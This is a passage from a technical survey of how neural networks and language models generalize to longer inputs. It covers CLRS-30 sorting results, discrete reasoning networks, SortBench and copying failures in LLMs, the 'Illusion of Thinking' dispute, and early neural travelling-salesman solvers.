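Each number in the list becomes a node, and in most of the networks every node can send messages to every other. A node starts with its number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its position in the list, scaled to the same range. The network must output a pointer from each node to the one just before it in sorted order, with the smallest number pointing to itself. For the list 42, 7, 19, 88, 23, the pointers go from 42 to 23, from 7 to itself, from 19 to 7, from 88 to 42 and from 23 to 19.

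To predict the pointers, the network scores every pair of nodes i and j, and node i points to the j with the highest score. A softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities, and training increases the probability of the correct pointer. The benchmark reports micro-F1, which here is the share of pointers that are correct. It penalizes a shifted list less than element-wise accuracy does. For example, the output 19, 23, 42, 88, 7 has no item at the right rank, but three of its five pointers are correct.

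A hint is a recorded intermediate state of the algorithm. For insertion sort on 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the states are:

1. 5, 2, 4, 3, 1
2. 2, 5, 4, 3, 1
3. 2, 4, 5, 3, 1
4. 2, 3, 4, 5, 1
5. 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The benchmark stores each state as pointers and marks the item being inserted and where it goes. At each step the network reads the input and the current hints, passes one round of messages, and predicts the next hints, which it reads at the following step. The textbook algorithm moves an item left one place at a time, but the benchmark skips those moves because a graph network can process all the places at once.

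### The scores of 2022

Veličković and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 1,000 recorded runs of each algorithm, all on 16 items. Each cell gives the percentage of correct pointers on new lists of 16, then on lists of 64:

| Network | How nodes exchange information | Insertion | Bubble | Heapsort | Quicksort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | not at all | 89.6 / 41.0 | 81.5 / 50.7 | 81.8 / 28.9 | 79.7 / 37.7 |
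| Graph attention | softmax attention | 95.2 / 29.5 | 95.4 / 9.9 | 87.2 / 10.4 | 93.0 / 7.6 |
| Memory network | attention over stored edges | 94.4 / 71.4 | 92.6 / 73.6 | 54.0 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 73.1 |
| Message passing | all pairs, keeping the largest values | 96.7 / 19.8 | 94.5 / 5.3 | 94.3 / 10.9 | 95.7 / 11.3 |
| Pointer graph network | only along pointers | 84.6 / 44.4 | 87.2 / 6.0 | 90.4 / 5.3 | 54.3 / 6.2 |

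At 64 items, the standard deviation over three seeds was below 5 points in every case except Deep Sets on heapsort, where it was 12.6. Variation between seeds therefore cannot explain drops of 50 points or more, and neither can all-or-nothing scoring. The spacing of the inputs does change with length. The average gap between neighboring values is about 0.06 for 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, and about 0.015 for 64.

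The message-passing network scored best on three of the four sorts at 16 items, but at 64 items it did worse on all four than Deep Sets, whose nodes never communicate. Its extra flexibility probably let it adapt to the size of the training lists. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) describes this as a general difficulty with the benchmark, because near-perfect scores at the training size don't help in choosing the network that will work on larger inputs.

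Later in 2022, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues improved the message-passing network in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*. The title refers to a single network that learned all thirty algorithms and on average matched networks trained on one algorithm each. Those specialists had the following scores at 64 items, with the spread over ten seeds; the group reported no scores at 16:

| | Insertion | Bubble | Heapsort | Quicksort |
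|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved specialist | 78.1 ± 4.6 | 67.7 ± 5.5 | 31.0 ± 5.8 | 64.6 ± 5.1 |

The average score across all thirty algorithms rose from 52% for the best earlier network to 76%. Sorting was the exception, as the old memory network still scored higher on three of the four sorting algorithms.

The group trained on lists of 4 to 16 items instead of only 16, and replaced the evenly spaced position values with random ones in the same order, much as Ruoss and colleagues did for transformers. They also used the Sinkhorn operator to address a common error on long lists, where two nodes pointed to the same predecessor, which cannot happen in a sorted list. The operator rescales the rows and columns of the table of pointer probabilities in turn until each sums to one. For example, if node P gives 60% to R and 40% to S, and node Q gives 90% to R and 10% to S, both choose R. After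 rescaling, P gives 29% to R and 71% to S, and Q gives the reverse, so P now points to S.

### How one mistake spreads

All four algorithms give the same output for the same list, yet the improved network scored 78% on insertion sort and 31% on heapsort. The difference must come from the steps the network was trained to imitate. In a long chain of steps, each step starts from the previous result, so a mistake can make every later step wrong.

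Take the list 42, 7, 19, 88, 23, 60, 70 and let insertion sort run correctly until it reaches 88. The number 88 should stay behind 42, but suppose that the network swaps the two. After that it makes no further mistakes:

| Item inserted | Correct state of the sorted part | State after the wrong swap |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 7, 19, 42, 88 | 7, 19, 88, 42 |
| 23 | 7, 19, 23, 42, 88 | 7, 19, 23, 88, 42 |
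| 60 | 7, 19, 23, 42, 60, 88 | 7, 19, 23, 88, 42, 60 |
| 70 | 7, 19, 23, 42, 60, 70, 88 | 7, 19, 23, 88, 42, 60, 70 |

When 60 arrives, the network compares it with 42, correctly finds that 42 is smaller, and stops. It never compares 60 with 88, because insertion sort relies on the earlier items being in order. Each number between 42 and 88 that arrives later also ends up at the wrong rank. One wrong swap has put four of the seven items at the wrong rank, although only two of the seven pointers are wrong.

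Longer lists give more opportunities for such a mistake. In training, the earlier items are always in order, so a mistake can leave the network in a state that may never have appeared there, which makes further mistakes more likely. The original version of the benchmark made this worse through teacher forcing, which meant that half of the time during training the network received the correct hints instead of its own predictions. Removing teacher forcing helped Ibarz and colleagues more than any of their other changes, and it made a large difference for sorting.

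These networks may not run the algorithm at all, so accumulated mistakes may not fully explain why they fail on larger inputs. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* tests this by training the official baseline on insertion sort and reading out its answer early. After four steps, the network's internal state already gave the sorted order for 32 of 64 lists, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. The network's error on the hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps, hardly fell over 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number. The early answers do not show which method the network used instead, but if a network skips the algorithm's steps, training on them does little to help it handle larger inputs.

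### Networks limited to a few discrete states

A network that carries real numbers from step to step can also drift, as small inaccuracies add up until one of them tips a decision. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, prevent this with three restrictions:

- After every step, the network replaces the state of each node and edge with one from a short, fixed list.
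- Attention is hard, so each node receives exactly one message, however many neighbours it has.
- Numbers such as edge weights stay outside the states. They only help to decide which message a node receives, and the network can move, add or increment them but not alter them in other ways.

The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes from *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a benchmark with larger and sparser graphs. On all six tasks, none of which was sorting, they got every node and every whole graph right at every size, with all five random seeds.

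Their comparison with older networks gives both kinds of score, which papers on the sorting tasks rarely do. These are the results of a pointer graph network on breadth-first search, which explores a graph layer by layer, and depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up:

| Nodes | Breadth-first: nodes right | Whole graphs right | Whole graphs if errors were independent | Depth-first: nodes right | Whole graphs right |
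|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 19.9% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 85% | 38.4% | 0% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 53% | 26.9% | 0% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 0.003% | 24.9% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 23.1% | 0% |

On breadth-first search, the whole-graph score drops sharply even though the network gets only slightly worse, so most of the drop comes from the scoring rule. On depth-first search, which must proceed one node at a time, both scores drop because the network itself fails.

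With finitely many states and one message per node, one can also list every situation a node can be in and check the network's response to each. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this, which let them guarantee correct results on graphs of any size. Without the discrete states, the same design did no better than the older networks.

The restrictions limit what the network can compute. A node that receives a single message cannot average its neighbours in one step, and the design cannot express some algorithms in CLRS-30. The network also needs hints during training. Without them, it never reached a perfect score on breadth-first search, even at the training size. It used its k states to label the distance from the start, and made errors on nodes further away than k.

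*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a network that links each item only to its neighbours and gives it one of six states, such as "the item now moving left". The network receives the result of each comparison instead of learning to compare. One extra node gathers information from the whole list, and a training signal shows it at each step whether the current insertion has finished. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128. A random list of 128 requires about 4,000 swaps, compared with about 60 for a list of 16, so the network made no mistakes over runs much longer than those in training. Without the signal about finished insertions, it sorted no lists, even at length 16.

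Discrete states keep small inaccuracies from building up into a wrong swap, and they keep the network within the set of states that occurred in training. They do not repair a wrong swap, which would spread through this network as it does in the table above.

### Perfect scores without the algorithm's steps

Later networks have surpassed the 2022 scores. G-ForgetNet (2024), which discards its internal memory at each step and starts again from the input and its predicted hints, reached 98.4% on insertion sort at 64 items. *FloydNet* (2026) reached 100% on all four sorts, with or without hints. In November 2026 Mohsenvand reported 100% on three of the sorts and 99.98% on quicksort, with a network trained only on answers. The test has 32 lists of 64 numbers, so 99.98% over three seeds is one wrong pointer in 6,144.

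Both of these newer networks keep a state for every pair of items and update it by looking at every possible third item. This design suits sorting because item a comes just before item b if a is smaller than b and no third item lies between them. The network can check all the third items at once, so there is no chain of insertions in which a mistake could spread. Mohsenvand's main version runs for eight rounds regardless of list length, so it cannot be carrying out insertion sort on 64 items. These networks learned to sort, but not by the textbook algorithm that CLRS-30 was designed to teach, and sorting correctly is enough for a perfect score. Their computing time grows with the cube of the list length, with 4,096 triples of items for a list of 16 and 262,144 for a list of 64.

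The drift still appears in depth-first search, which offers no such shortcut. The main version, which carries real numbers from round to round, got 73% of the pointers right at 64 nodes. A version that rebuilds its state each round from the input and a set of yes-or-no bits got every pointer right at 64, 96 and 128 nodes. It learned this without hints, unlike the discrete network of 2024. The two versions also compare numbers differently, so the gain may not come from the bits alone.

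### The same algorithms as text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the recorded runs into text for language models. For insertion sort, the prompt contains a list such as 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, and the model must write the list after each insertion and then the sorted result. This output grows with the square of the list's length, reaching about 4,000 numbers for a list of 64. Answers are scored by whether the final list matches exactly.

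The researchers trained Gemma 2B on all thirty algorithms at selected sizes and tested it on sizes up to 64 that fitted into its 8,192-token input window. Randomised positions helped, but the gain soon faded on sizes beyond those in training. The researchers conclude that "language models barely extrapolate at all", whereas graph networks easily handle inputs four times as large as those in training. They suspect the cause is that a language model writes its answer one token at a time, while a graph network can predict all the pointers at once.

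The comparison exaggerates the difference because the two benchmarks score answers differently. The improved graph networks of 2022 got at most 78% of the pointers right on any sorting algorithm at 64 items, so few of those lists can have been entirely correct. Even G-ForgetNet, which got 98.4% of the pointers right, would get only about 36% of whole lists right if its errors were independent.

The 2024 result is also weak evidence about current models. In a small test, Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra questions in the CLRS-Text format, eight from each of eight algorithms, with reasoning but no tools. Without special training on the task, the model answered all 64 exactly at 16 items and 63 of 64 at 64 items. On graph problems of 64 nodes, it wrote 3,759 to 23,575 tokens per answer.

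## Large language models asked to sort lists

Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, and outsiders rarely know the length of the longest sorted list in it. Researchers therefore usually can't tell when a test list is longer than those in training, and can only record how results change as lists grow. The CLRS-Text experiments fine-tuned a small model on recorded runs of algorithms, whereas *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) simply asked seven widely used models to sort.

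### How SortBench works

The prompt gives a list in the notation of the programming language Python and asks for the sorted list and nothing else. The lists have 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 items, with ten lists for each length and task. There are 18 tasks, which makes 1,440 lists:

- Three basic tasks use integers from 0 to 1,000, decimals in the same range, and English words.
- Nine advanced tasks use awkward items, such as integers just above ten million, decimals below 0.0001, negative numbers, random five-letter strings, and numbers written out as words.
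- Six debugging tasks use basic lists that are already in order or that contain every item twice.

Each answer gets three scores between 0 and 1. The order score looks only at the model's output:

order = 1 − (UP + UN) / 2

UP is the share of all pairs that are in the wrong order, and UN is the same share for direct neighbours. The faithfulness score compares the items in the output with those in the input:

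faithfulness = 1 − (I⁺ + I⁻) / 2

I⁺ is the number of added items and I⁻ the number of missing ones, both divided by the length of the original list. The format score is 1 for a valid Python list, 0.75 for small faults such as a missing closing bracket, 0.5 if Herbold needed a special program to find the list in the output, and 0 if there was no usable list. The total is

score = format × (order + faithfulness) / 2

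If a model sorts the list 42, 7, 19, 88, 23 as 7, 19, 42, 23, 88, one of ten pairs and one of four neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the order score is 0.825 and the total is 0.91. If the model instead answers 7, 19, 23, 88, leaving out 42, the order score is 1, faithfulness is 0.9 and the total is 0.95.

This scoring gives high totals to long lists with a few mistakes. If a list of 256 items comes back in order but with two missing, its faithfulness is 0.996 and its total is 0.998, but its exact match is 0. If one of the missing items is the smallest, element-wise accuracy is 0 too. An answer that leaves out half of the items still scores 0.875. Returning a shuffled list unchanged scores about 0.75, because half of the pairs are in the right order by chance and no item is missing.

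A model's score for a task is an average over the lists, weighted by length, so lists of 256 items count for half of it.

### The results of early 2025

These are the averages over all 18 tasks:

| Model | Total | Order | Faithfulness | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.842 | 0.919 | 0.823 | 0.963 |
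| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.819 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.795 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.704 | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-r1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.524 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

All of these models are now old, so the table is best read as a record of that period. Two of them, o3-mini and DeepSeek-r1, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. o3-mini's total of 0.977 could mean that it got a few lists badly wrong or that it left 9% of the items out of every list, so the total does not show how many lists it got entirely right.

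The models were better at ordering items than at keeping them. On the basic tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 for order and 0.912 for faithfulness. If all the lost faithfulness came from omissions, about 18% of the items were missing. Its faithfulness on the debugging tasks was almost the same, 0.913, although half of those lists were already sorted and the model only had to repeat them. This suggests most of its losses came from copying long lists, not from comparing items.

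On lists of up to eight items, the differences between the seven models were not statistically significant. The differences grew with length, and nearly all were significant at 256 items. Length in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, seems to matter as well as the number of items. Llama's results dropped sharply at 256 items for every task, and earlier for decimals and random strings, which take more tokens each. o3-mini's faithfulness also fell on long lists of such items. All the lists and their answers fitted within the models' input windows, so a lack of room cannot explain the drop.

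On the advanced tasks, DeepSeek-r1's order score sometimes rose with list length while its faithfulness fell steeply. Its outputs were in order but did not contain the same items as the input lists. Measured by order score alone, the model would have appeared to improve in those cases.

Models can also add items they remember from training. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4.1 had to put some of the US presidents in chronological order. With up to ten names, it never left any out or made any up. With 40 names, 85% of its answers included presidents who were not in the prompt, often recent ones such as Obama and Biden. The model may have been reciting the full list it knew. As the lists grew, the correlation between its order and the correct one fell, then recovered as they approached the complete list, while the share of exactly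 correct answers fell sharply.

### When reasoning makes the answer worse

The clearest weakness of o3-mini was sorting numbers written as words. It was asked to sort strings, so "three, eleven, forty" should become "eleven, forty, three", but it often converted the words to integers and returned 3, 11, 40. This output scores high on order but 0 on faithfulness, because it contains none of the original items, so its total is at most 0.5. Models that answered without written reasoning did not make this mistake. The mistake has little to do with list length, since the conversion would be just as wrong for three items.

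DeepSeek-r1's trouble was overthinking. Its reasoning usually began with a correct description of the task, and when it stopped there the answer was usually fine. Otherwise Herbold found three common patterns:

1. The model compared words letter by letter for so long that it lost sight of the instruction, and finally wrote a general explanation of sorting.
2. It looked for a relationship between the numbers, such as a formula that generated them, and described that instead.
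3. It repeated the whole list many times to check it, and risked losing items each time.

On average, the model reasoned longest when it failed to produce a usable list, and much less when it produced a valid one. Harder lists might partly explain the longer reasoning, but the transcripts support Herbold's view that the model was distracted. The best and worst models in the table, o3-mini and DeepSeek-r1, both used reasoning, so general claims about its effect need caution.

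### Copying long lists in 2026

Newer studies have focused on copying, the part of the task where the SortBench models lost most of their items. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, most of them older ones with public weights, to copy 100, 300 or 500 numbers of about 28 digits each into a program. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b copied every number in all of its 100-number runs. No model made a complete copy in any of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers.

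Exact match therefore falls from 100% to 0% for gpt-oss-120b, and the share of numbers copied falls from 100% to 73.9% and then 35.9%. Turning these shares into counts gives a different picture:

| Numbers copied | List of 100 | List of 300 | List of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, average | 100 | 222 | 179 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best run | 100 | 269 | 271 |
| gpt-oss-20b, average | 100 | 159 | 129 |
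| gpt-oss-20b, best run | 100 | 265 | 259 |

The best runs end at about 260 to 270 numbers whether the list has 300 or 500. If the cause were an error rate per number, the best runs on the longer list should have gone further. A cap on output length fits better. Haque and colleagues mention this possibility but had no data on output lengths to test it. They instead emphasise a falling accuracy per number, which may be true of the weaker models. A cap cannot explain why, across all the models, 45% of the runs at 300 numbers and 57% at 500 contained none of the right numbers.

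Stronger models have trouble with lists of this length too, at least when the contents repeat. Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026). One task was to rewrite 200 to 500 measurements, each with at most two decimal places, as a Python list. The values repeated in a cycle of two to ten numbers. Another task was to copy strings up to about 4,000 symbols long that contained only two different symbols. Accuracy fell with length in all five models and was often well below 50%. Gemini ran with little written reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen with none.

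The proposed cause is a shortcut in how models copy lists. To copy the 300th item, a model can track its position and fetch item 300 from the input, or it can match the last few items it has written to the same items in the input and copy whatever follows. The second method is easier to learn and works well on a list without repeats. But if the same ten numbers recur thirty times, the last few items match in thirty places. Each match still gives the right next number but doesn't show how many cycles are left, so the model may stop too early or too late.

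Other results fit this account. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one model copied a repetitive sequence exactly up to 420 items, but beyond that it left out whole blocks and ended 50 to 200 items short. Another copied exactly up to 448 items and then duplicated material, adding up to 475 items. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 letters b, although leading models copy random strings accurately.

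Wen and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes only the positional encoding. Rotary encoding uses distances, but the distance between an item and its copy depends on the length of the list. The new encoding starts a row at each line break and gives every item a row and a column, so an item and its copy are always in matching columns. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on general text, then fine-tuned them to copy. On strings about four times as long as those in fine-tuning, exact match was 92% with the new encoding and 0% with rotary encoding. The positional encoding was therefore a large part of the problem in these small models, though the experiment does not prove the same for the five large ones.

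Sorting is less exposed to this problem than copying, because only lists with repeated values require the model to count.

### Which lengths models handle

Strong models can now sort lists of up to 64 items without tools with little trouble, judging by Mohsenvand's small test of GPT-6 Astra with written reasoning. A good open model can also copy 100 long numbers reliably. From about 200 items, success depends on what the list contains. Leading models of mid-2026 failed on repetitive lists when they used little or no written reasoning. Ordinary integers without repeats are easier, and o3-mini came close to sorting 256 of them reliably in early 2025. None of these tests measured how well a model of late 2026 sorts several hundred items in its own output.

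Better prompts did not remove the effect of list length in a small model. *SEPO* (2026) describes an automatic method for improving prompts, which fixed invented words and format errors when Llama 3.1 8B sorted words. Accuracy still fell from 79% on lists of up to five words to 31% on lists of 16 or more.

### Sorting with a program

A model that can run code can instead write a short program that calls a standard sorting routine. The program is the same few lines for ten numbers or ten million, so the model's own work doesn't grow with the list. A correct result shows that the model can write and use such a program, but not that it can sort a list in its own output.

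A program that reads the numbers directly from a file cannot drop any, but if they are only in the prompt, the model must first retype them into the code and can make any of the copying errors described above. If it makes one, the program will sort the wrong list without any error message. The model can also lose items if it copies the program's output into its answer. Haque's group recommends keeping the data in a separate file and checking it with a checksum, a short code computed from the data that changes if a digit is lost.

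The model must also choose the right ordering rule. Python sorts the strings "9", "10" and "100" as "10", "100", "9" because it compares them character by character. A program that converts number words to integers would make the same mistake as o3-mini on lists of any length.

The most direct comparison of the same model with and without code comes from addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports tests on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each, with 100 sums at each length. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided this drop. It still had to copy the two numbers into its code, but they had at most 200 digits in total, far fewer than a list of several hundred decimals.

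A third arrangement suits items that no ordinary program can compare, such as product reviews to be ranked by usefulness. In *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025), a conventional sorting algorithm stores the list and uses the model only to decide which of two items should come first. The model never writes out the list, so it cannot lose items, though a wrong comparison can still put some in the wrong place. One version uses the bitonic sorting network, the same schedule of comparisons that Petersen's group made differentiable. It sorts 256 items with 4,608 comparisons, many of which can run at the same time.

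Another way to sort a list with a language model is to score each item separately and sort the scores. In the tests in *RLPO* (2026), a model that wrote out a complete ranking of reviews did much worse with 20 and 30 reviews and failed with 50, often because it left some out. Methods built on separate scores did not fail in this way.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The difference between carrying out a long procedure and writing a program for it was central to a 2025 dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under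 rules about who may be left together. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in response that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that long lists of moves can exceed the models' output limits. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. In a few trials, models asked for a program instead of a list of moves usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

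The objection about River Crossing was right, and the revised paper leaves out the impossible cases and towers of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains less, because the models already failed at about eight disks, which take 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the failures came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Such a misjudgment could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move.

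Later tests support parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which should have removed any problem with output length. The model still failed at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so size alone was a poor measure of difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes runs with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No output reached the limit, and the paper concludes that the limit was not the main cause of failure.

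In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), language models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves. The method splits the work into single moves and has several model calls vote on each one, so one call's mistake rarely carries over to the next move. Without such correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake.

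## Early neural solvers for the travelling salesman problem

A language model can sort a long list by writing a program, but there is no such easy way to solve large travelling salesman problems exactly, so a learned method would be more useful there. The neural networks of 2015 to 2020 built good tours through 20 to 100 points, but on maps with more points than those in training, their tours were often much longer than the shortest possible.

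### Pointer Networks

Earlier sequence networks chose each output from a fixed vocabulary. In a tour, the possible outputs are the points on the map, and their number changes from map to map. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, got round this by using attention weights as the output. One recurrent network, which reads its input item by item, turns the coordinates of each point j into a vector eⱼ. A second recurrent network, whose state at each step is a vector d, builds the tour. It scores every point with

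uⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂d)

where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. A softmax over the scores gives each point's probability of coming next, and the coordinates of the chosen point are the input to the next step.

The formula works for any number of points. The authors trained one network on maps of 5 to 20 points with optimal tours and tested it on maps of up to 50. For the larger maps they had no optimal tours, so the table compares the network with a conventional program based on Christofides' algorithm:

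| Points | Network's average tour | Conventional program | Network's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.88 | 3.85 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 4.30 | 4.24 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 5.91 | 5.23 | 13% |
| 50 | 7.66 | 5.79 | 32% |

Another network, trained on the conventional program's tours of 50-point maps, produced tours with an average length of 6.09, an excess of 5%. The architecture could therefore handle 50 points, and most of the 32% came from the change in size. These figures depend on a search that considers only valid tours. Without that restriction, the network found no valid tour for at least 10% of the maps with more than 20 points, because it repeated or skipped points.

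### The Attention Model

The Attention Model of Kool and colleagues replaces the recurrent networks with attention and divides the work between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder runs once per map. Its three attention layers give each point a vector of 128 numbers that reflects the point's position and the points around it.

At each step, the decoder's query combines the vectors of the latest point and the starting point with the average of all the point vectors, which summarizes the map. The decoder can ignore the other visited points because the remaining task is always to find a short path from the latest point through the unvisited ones back to the start. It limits the scores to between −10 and 10, then masks the visited points.

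For the five-point map A (0, 0), B (4, 0), C (4, 3), D (2, 5), E (0, 3), the steps might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Latest point | Masked | Probabilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B 30%, C 3%, D 2%, E 65% | E |
| E | A, E | B 1%, C 9%, D 90% | D |
| D | A, D, E | B 4%, C 96% | C |
| C | A, C, D, E | B 100% | B |

The tour then returns to A, and its length is 15.7, the shortest possible.

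The group trained the network with a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient of the expected tour length as

(L − b) · ∇ log p

where L is the length of a sampled tour, p is the probability the network gave that tour (the product of its step probabilities) and b is a baseline. If the tour is longer than the baseline, training makes every choice in it less likely, and if it is shorter, more likely. A baseline is needed because some maps simply require longer tours than others. Kool's baseline is the tour that a frozen copy of the best network so far builds by always taking the most probable point.

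Suppose the network samples the crossing tour A–C–B–D–E–A, with length 19.2, and the frozen copy builds the tour of length 15.7. Training then makes every choice in the crossing tour less likely, even D–E and E–A, which belong to the shortest tour. Training distinguishes good choices from bad ones only over many samples, and the network trains on 128 million random maps.

These are the optimality gaps when the training and test sizes match, along with two hand-written rules:

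| Method | 20 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model, most probable point at each step | 0.34% | 1.76% | 4.53% |
| Attention Model, best of 1,280 sampled tours | 0.08% | 0.52% | 2.26% |
| Farthest insertion | 2.36% | 5.53% | 7.59% |
| Nearest unvisited point | 17.2% | 22.9% | 24.7% |

Farthest insertion starts with a small tour and repeatedly adds the point farthest from it, at the place that lengthens the tour least. The network beats both rules, but its gap grows with problem size even when it is trained and tested on the same size. Because the gap is a percentage of the tour length, making more decisions would not raise it by itself, so the decisions must also be getting worse.

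### POMO

A closed tour through n points can start at any of them without changing the route. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) trained the Attention Model to build one tour from each starting point and used the average length of these tours as the baseline.

On the five-point map, suppose the tours from three starting points have length 15.7 and the other two have length 19.2. The baseline is their average, 17.1, so the short tours are 1.4 below it and the long ones 2.1 above it. With a frozen copy of the model as the baseline, most sampled tours count as failures, because they are rarely shorter than the tour the copy builds by always taking its most probable choice. The average also needs no second network, and the encoder still runs only once per map. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) still used the average as its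 baseline.

To solve a new map, POMO builds a tour from every starting point on eight versions of the map (the original and seven flipped or rotated copies) and keeps the shortest. With 100 points, it builds 800 tours, and its gap was 0.14%, against 2.26% for the best of Kool's 1,280 samples. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later reported a gap of 0.36% without the flipped and rotated copies and 0.13% with them, so part of POMO's accuracy comes from having more tours to choose from.

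### Testing at other sizes

Manchanda, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization Heuristics*, tested the Attention Model and a heatmap solver at sizes other than those they were trained on. Each figure is the average gap over 5,000 maps:

| Network | Training size | 20 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 20 | 0.08% | 1.78% | 22.61% |
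| Attention Model | 50 | 0.35% | 0.52% | 2.95% |
| Attention Model | 100 | 3.78% | 2.33% | 2.26% |
| Heatmap solver | 20 | 1.83% | 38.66% | 77.31% |
| Heatmap solver | 50 | 22.05% | 5.10% | 43.76% |
| Heatmap solver | 100 | 43.86% | 37.26% | 14.79% |

The Attention Model trained on 20 points is only slightly better on 100 points than always going to the nearest unvisited point, and the heatmap solver is three times worse than that rule. The Attention Model's performance drops much less on 100 points if it was trained on 50 points instead of 20. After training on 100 points, it also does worse than farthest insertion on 20 points, although such maps are easy. When training and test sizes match, the figures for the Attention Model equal those Kool and colleagues reported for the best of 1,280 samples, so the gaps for single tours are probably larger.

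Manchanda and colleagues also tried to improve performance on larger maps. They trained the Attention Model on maps of 10 to 50 points with a procedure designed to make later adaptation easy, then fine-tuned it for 50 steps on 3,000 maps of the new size. At 100 points, the gap for single tours fell from 7.10% to 5.58%, slightly below the 5.96% of a network trained for 24 hours on 100-point maps. At 150 points, the gap was 9.84% for the fine-tuned network and 12.08% for the one trained at that size, but farthest insertion reached 8.55% without training.

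### Points get closer together

Suppose that n random points lie in a square with sides of length 1. Ignoring the edges, the chance that no other point lies within a distance r of a given point is about exp(−nπr²). The average distance to the nearest neighbour is the integral of this chance over all r:

∫ exp(−nπr²) dr = 1 / (2√n) = 0.5/√n

The last column of the table gives the average number of other points within 0.11 of a given point, which is the typical distance to the nearest neighbour on a 20-point map:

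| Points | Average distance to nearest neighbour | Other points within 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 39 |

A network trained on 20-point maps rarely has to choose between several neighbours within 0.016 of a point. About one such map in seven contains a pair of points that close, but only about 0.01% of the points on these maps have two such neighbours, compared with 19% on 1,000-point maps. Similar crowding made the single-stage sorting networks of Gatmiry's group fail.

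Enlarging the map seems an obvious solution. Multiplying all the coordinates of a 1,000-point map by 7 gives it the spacing of a 20-point map and leaves the best tour unchanged. But the coordinates now run up to 7, and the network has only seen values up to 1. Manchanda and colleagues tested the Attention Model on 40 points in squares of different sizes:

| Side of the training square | Tested on side 1 | Side 5 | Side 10 |
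|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48% | 282.55% | 292.39% |
| 5 | 32.84% | 1.44% | 13.83% |
| 10 | 98.62% | 7.12% | 1.53% |

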